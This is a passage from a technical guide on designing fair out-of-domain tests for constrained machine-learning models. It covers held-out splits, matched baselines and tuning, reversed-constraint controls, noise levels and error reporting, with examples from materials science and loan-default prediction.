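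A group of materials left out of training can still lie inside the training domain. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests, each of which held out a whole group of materials, such as all those containing one chemical element. In one set of tests by element, a neural network had a normalized mean squared error (NMSE) below 5 on 85 percent of the elements. Most of the held-out materials across the 700 tests lay in regions that the training data covered well. In the tests where they did not, more training data or longer training helped very little and sometimes made the predictions worse. After choosing a split, an engineer should therefore check the ranges or the density of the inputs to see whether the test points are outside the training domain.

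*How Far Can You Grow?* (2026) clearly separates in-domain from out-of-domain prediction. It tests models that generate the atomic structures of particles, trained on particles with radii between 8 and 28 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). One test set contains sizes the researchers left out from the middle of that range, and another contains radii of 6, 7, 29 and 30 ångströms. The same fitted model therefore gets an in-domain score on unseen sizes and an out-of-domain score on sizes below and above the training range.

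Other studies of materials define the held-out region differently. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) divides materials into clusters by their inputs and holds out the cluster farthest from the average. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) holds out materials with rare inputs or rare outputs. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) includes a test on outputs beyond those in the training set.

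| What the engineer holds out | What the test measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random measurements | In-domain error | Similar measurements stay in the training data |
| A named group, such as one material | Prediction for a new group | The group may lie inside the training domain |
| Blocks of land | Prediction for an unsampled area | The inputs there may be familiar |
| One end of an input's range | Extrapolation in one direction | Fewer data remain for fitting |
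| The margins of every range | Mild extrapolation in all directions | With many inputs, the margins contain most of the data |
| A distant cluster or sparse points | Prediction for unusual combinations of inputs | The result depends on the measure of distance or density |
| The highest outputs | Prediction of record values | The inputs may be ordinary, and noise inflates some of the chosen outputs |

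The most direct test of a constraint on temperature is to hold out the hot end of the range. In a second test, the engineer could hold out a combination, such as high pressure with low temperature.

The choice of split can also change which model looks best. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), one of three spatial models scored best on a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra coefficients, but worst when the test held out whole regions. *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) found that air pollution models had larger errors when tested with spatial blocks, but their ranking stayed the same.

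### Baselines and tuning

The main comparison is between a constrained model and an unconstrained one of the same class. If the engineer compares constrained polynomials with an unconstrained neural network, any difference could come from the model class rather than the constraint. Comparing the best of several constrained models with the best of fewer unconstrained ones, as Haider and colleagues did, favours the constrained models because there are more of them to choose from.

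The engineer should also fit a third model of the same class without the constrained input. If it predicts as well outside the training domain as the other two, the test can't show that the constraint made good use of that input. If it predicts better, the relation found inside the training domain is misleading outside it. When the constraints include limits on the output, the engineer should also test the unconstrained model with its predictions clipped to those limits. Clipping alone may account for most of the gain, as it would have for polynomials on the Pagie problem.

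Each model should also get the same amount of tuning. In Kronberger and colleagues' study, constrained polynomials had the lowest errors, but in the later experiments by Haider and colleagues, they ranked well below the best genetic searches. Haider and colleagues attribute the reversal to tuning. They had looked for better settings for the genetic searches, and had changed how they chose the polynomials' settings in a way that helped at high noise but increased the error at low noise.

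Equal tuning means searching the same settings for both models, even if the chosen settings differ. A constrained model may need more trees or a higher degree than an unconstrained one. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how monotonicity constraints affect predictions of loan defaults and bankruptcies. He used the same data splits and list of settings, usually 625 combinations, for both versions of each model, and selected the settings for each version separately.

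For extrapolation, the tuning should also use a held-out region, because the settings with the lowest in-domain error may extrapolate badly. The clutch engineer could fit each candidate between 50 and 85 °C and choose the settings that predict best between 85 and 109 °C. The upper limit, 109 °C, is again at about 2.4 on the rescaled axis. The engineer would then refit the chosen model between 50 and 109 °C and use the hotter tests only once, for the final score.

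### A deliberately false constraint

Like Vallon and colleagues, Koklev reversed every constraint, for example by requiring that the risk of default never rise with debt. Across five data sets, the correct constraints reduced the AUC of one type of boosted tree by 0.9 percent on average, and the reversed ones by 8.6 percent. On one data set with 150,000 borrowers, the losses were 0.2 and 21.2 percent.

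Kriuk's bound makes this control more informative. A model that ignores an input also satisfies the reversed constraint, so reversing a constraint can't worsen performance by more than the ablation gap, apart from errors in fitting. A loss of 21.2 percent therefore implies that the constrained inputs contain a lot of information that the other inputs don't, so the loss of only 0.2 percent under the correct constraints is good evidence that those constraints agree with the data.

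Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 inputs in a data set of Polish companies. The reversed constraints reduced performance only 1.6 times as much as the supposedly correct ones did. Some of those may have been wrong, or the constraints may have been too restrictive together. Reversing one constraint at a time could help find the cause.

An out-of-domain test should also include a model fitted with the constraint reversed, as a comparison. Any constraint makes a model less flexible, which may be enough to prevent wild predictions. If the true and reversed constraints reduce the out-of-domain error by the same amount, the benefit comes from the loss of flexibility, and a simpler model might do as well. If the true constraint reduces the error more, the engineer can credit only the difference to the physics.

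### Noise, distance and extreme errors

The effect of a constraint often changes with the noise, so testing it at one noise level isn't enough. An engineer can set the noise level directly in a simulation, or, with real data, add noise to the training measurements and leave the test measurements unchanged. If the constraint helps by removing the effects of noise, its benefit should generally grow as the noise increases. A benefit that stays the same probably has another cause, such as a change in how the model extrapolates.

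The engineer should also report the error at several distances from the training data, because a single average could hide that a constraint helps close to the boundary and does harm farther out. For the clutch, the engineer could split the hot tests into four groups, each covering about 10 °C.

Repeated fits need both a median and some measure of the worst results. Suppose an unconstrained search has an NMSE of 5 in 27 runs and 5,000 in the other three, while the constrained search has an NMSE of 6 in all 30. The unconstrained search looks slightly better by median (5 versus 6) but far worse by mean (504.5 versus 6). The engineer also needs to know that one unconstrained run in ten fails badly, which the share of runs with an NMSE above 100 would show.

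Both versions should use the same training samples and test points, so that the engineer can calculate the difference between them in each repetition. Koklev estimates the uncertainty of that difference by redrawing the test records at random 1,000 times and scoring both models on each draw. Kriuk redraws whole blocks of land, because fires in the same block are not independent. The clutch engineer should likewise redraw whole plates if each plate went through many tests, because a thousand measurements from five plates contain much less evidence about a new plate than a thousand independent measurements would.
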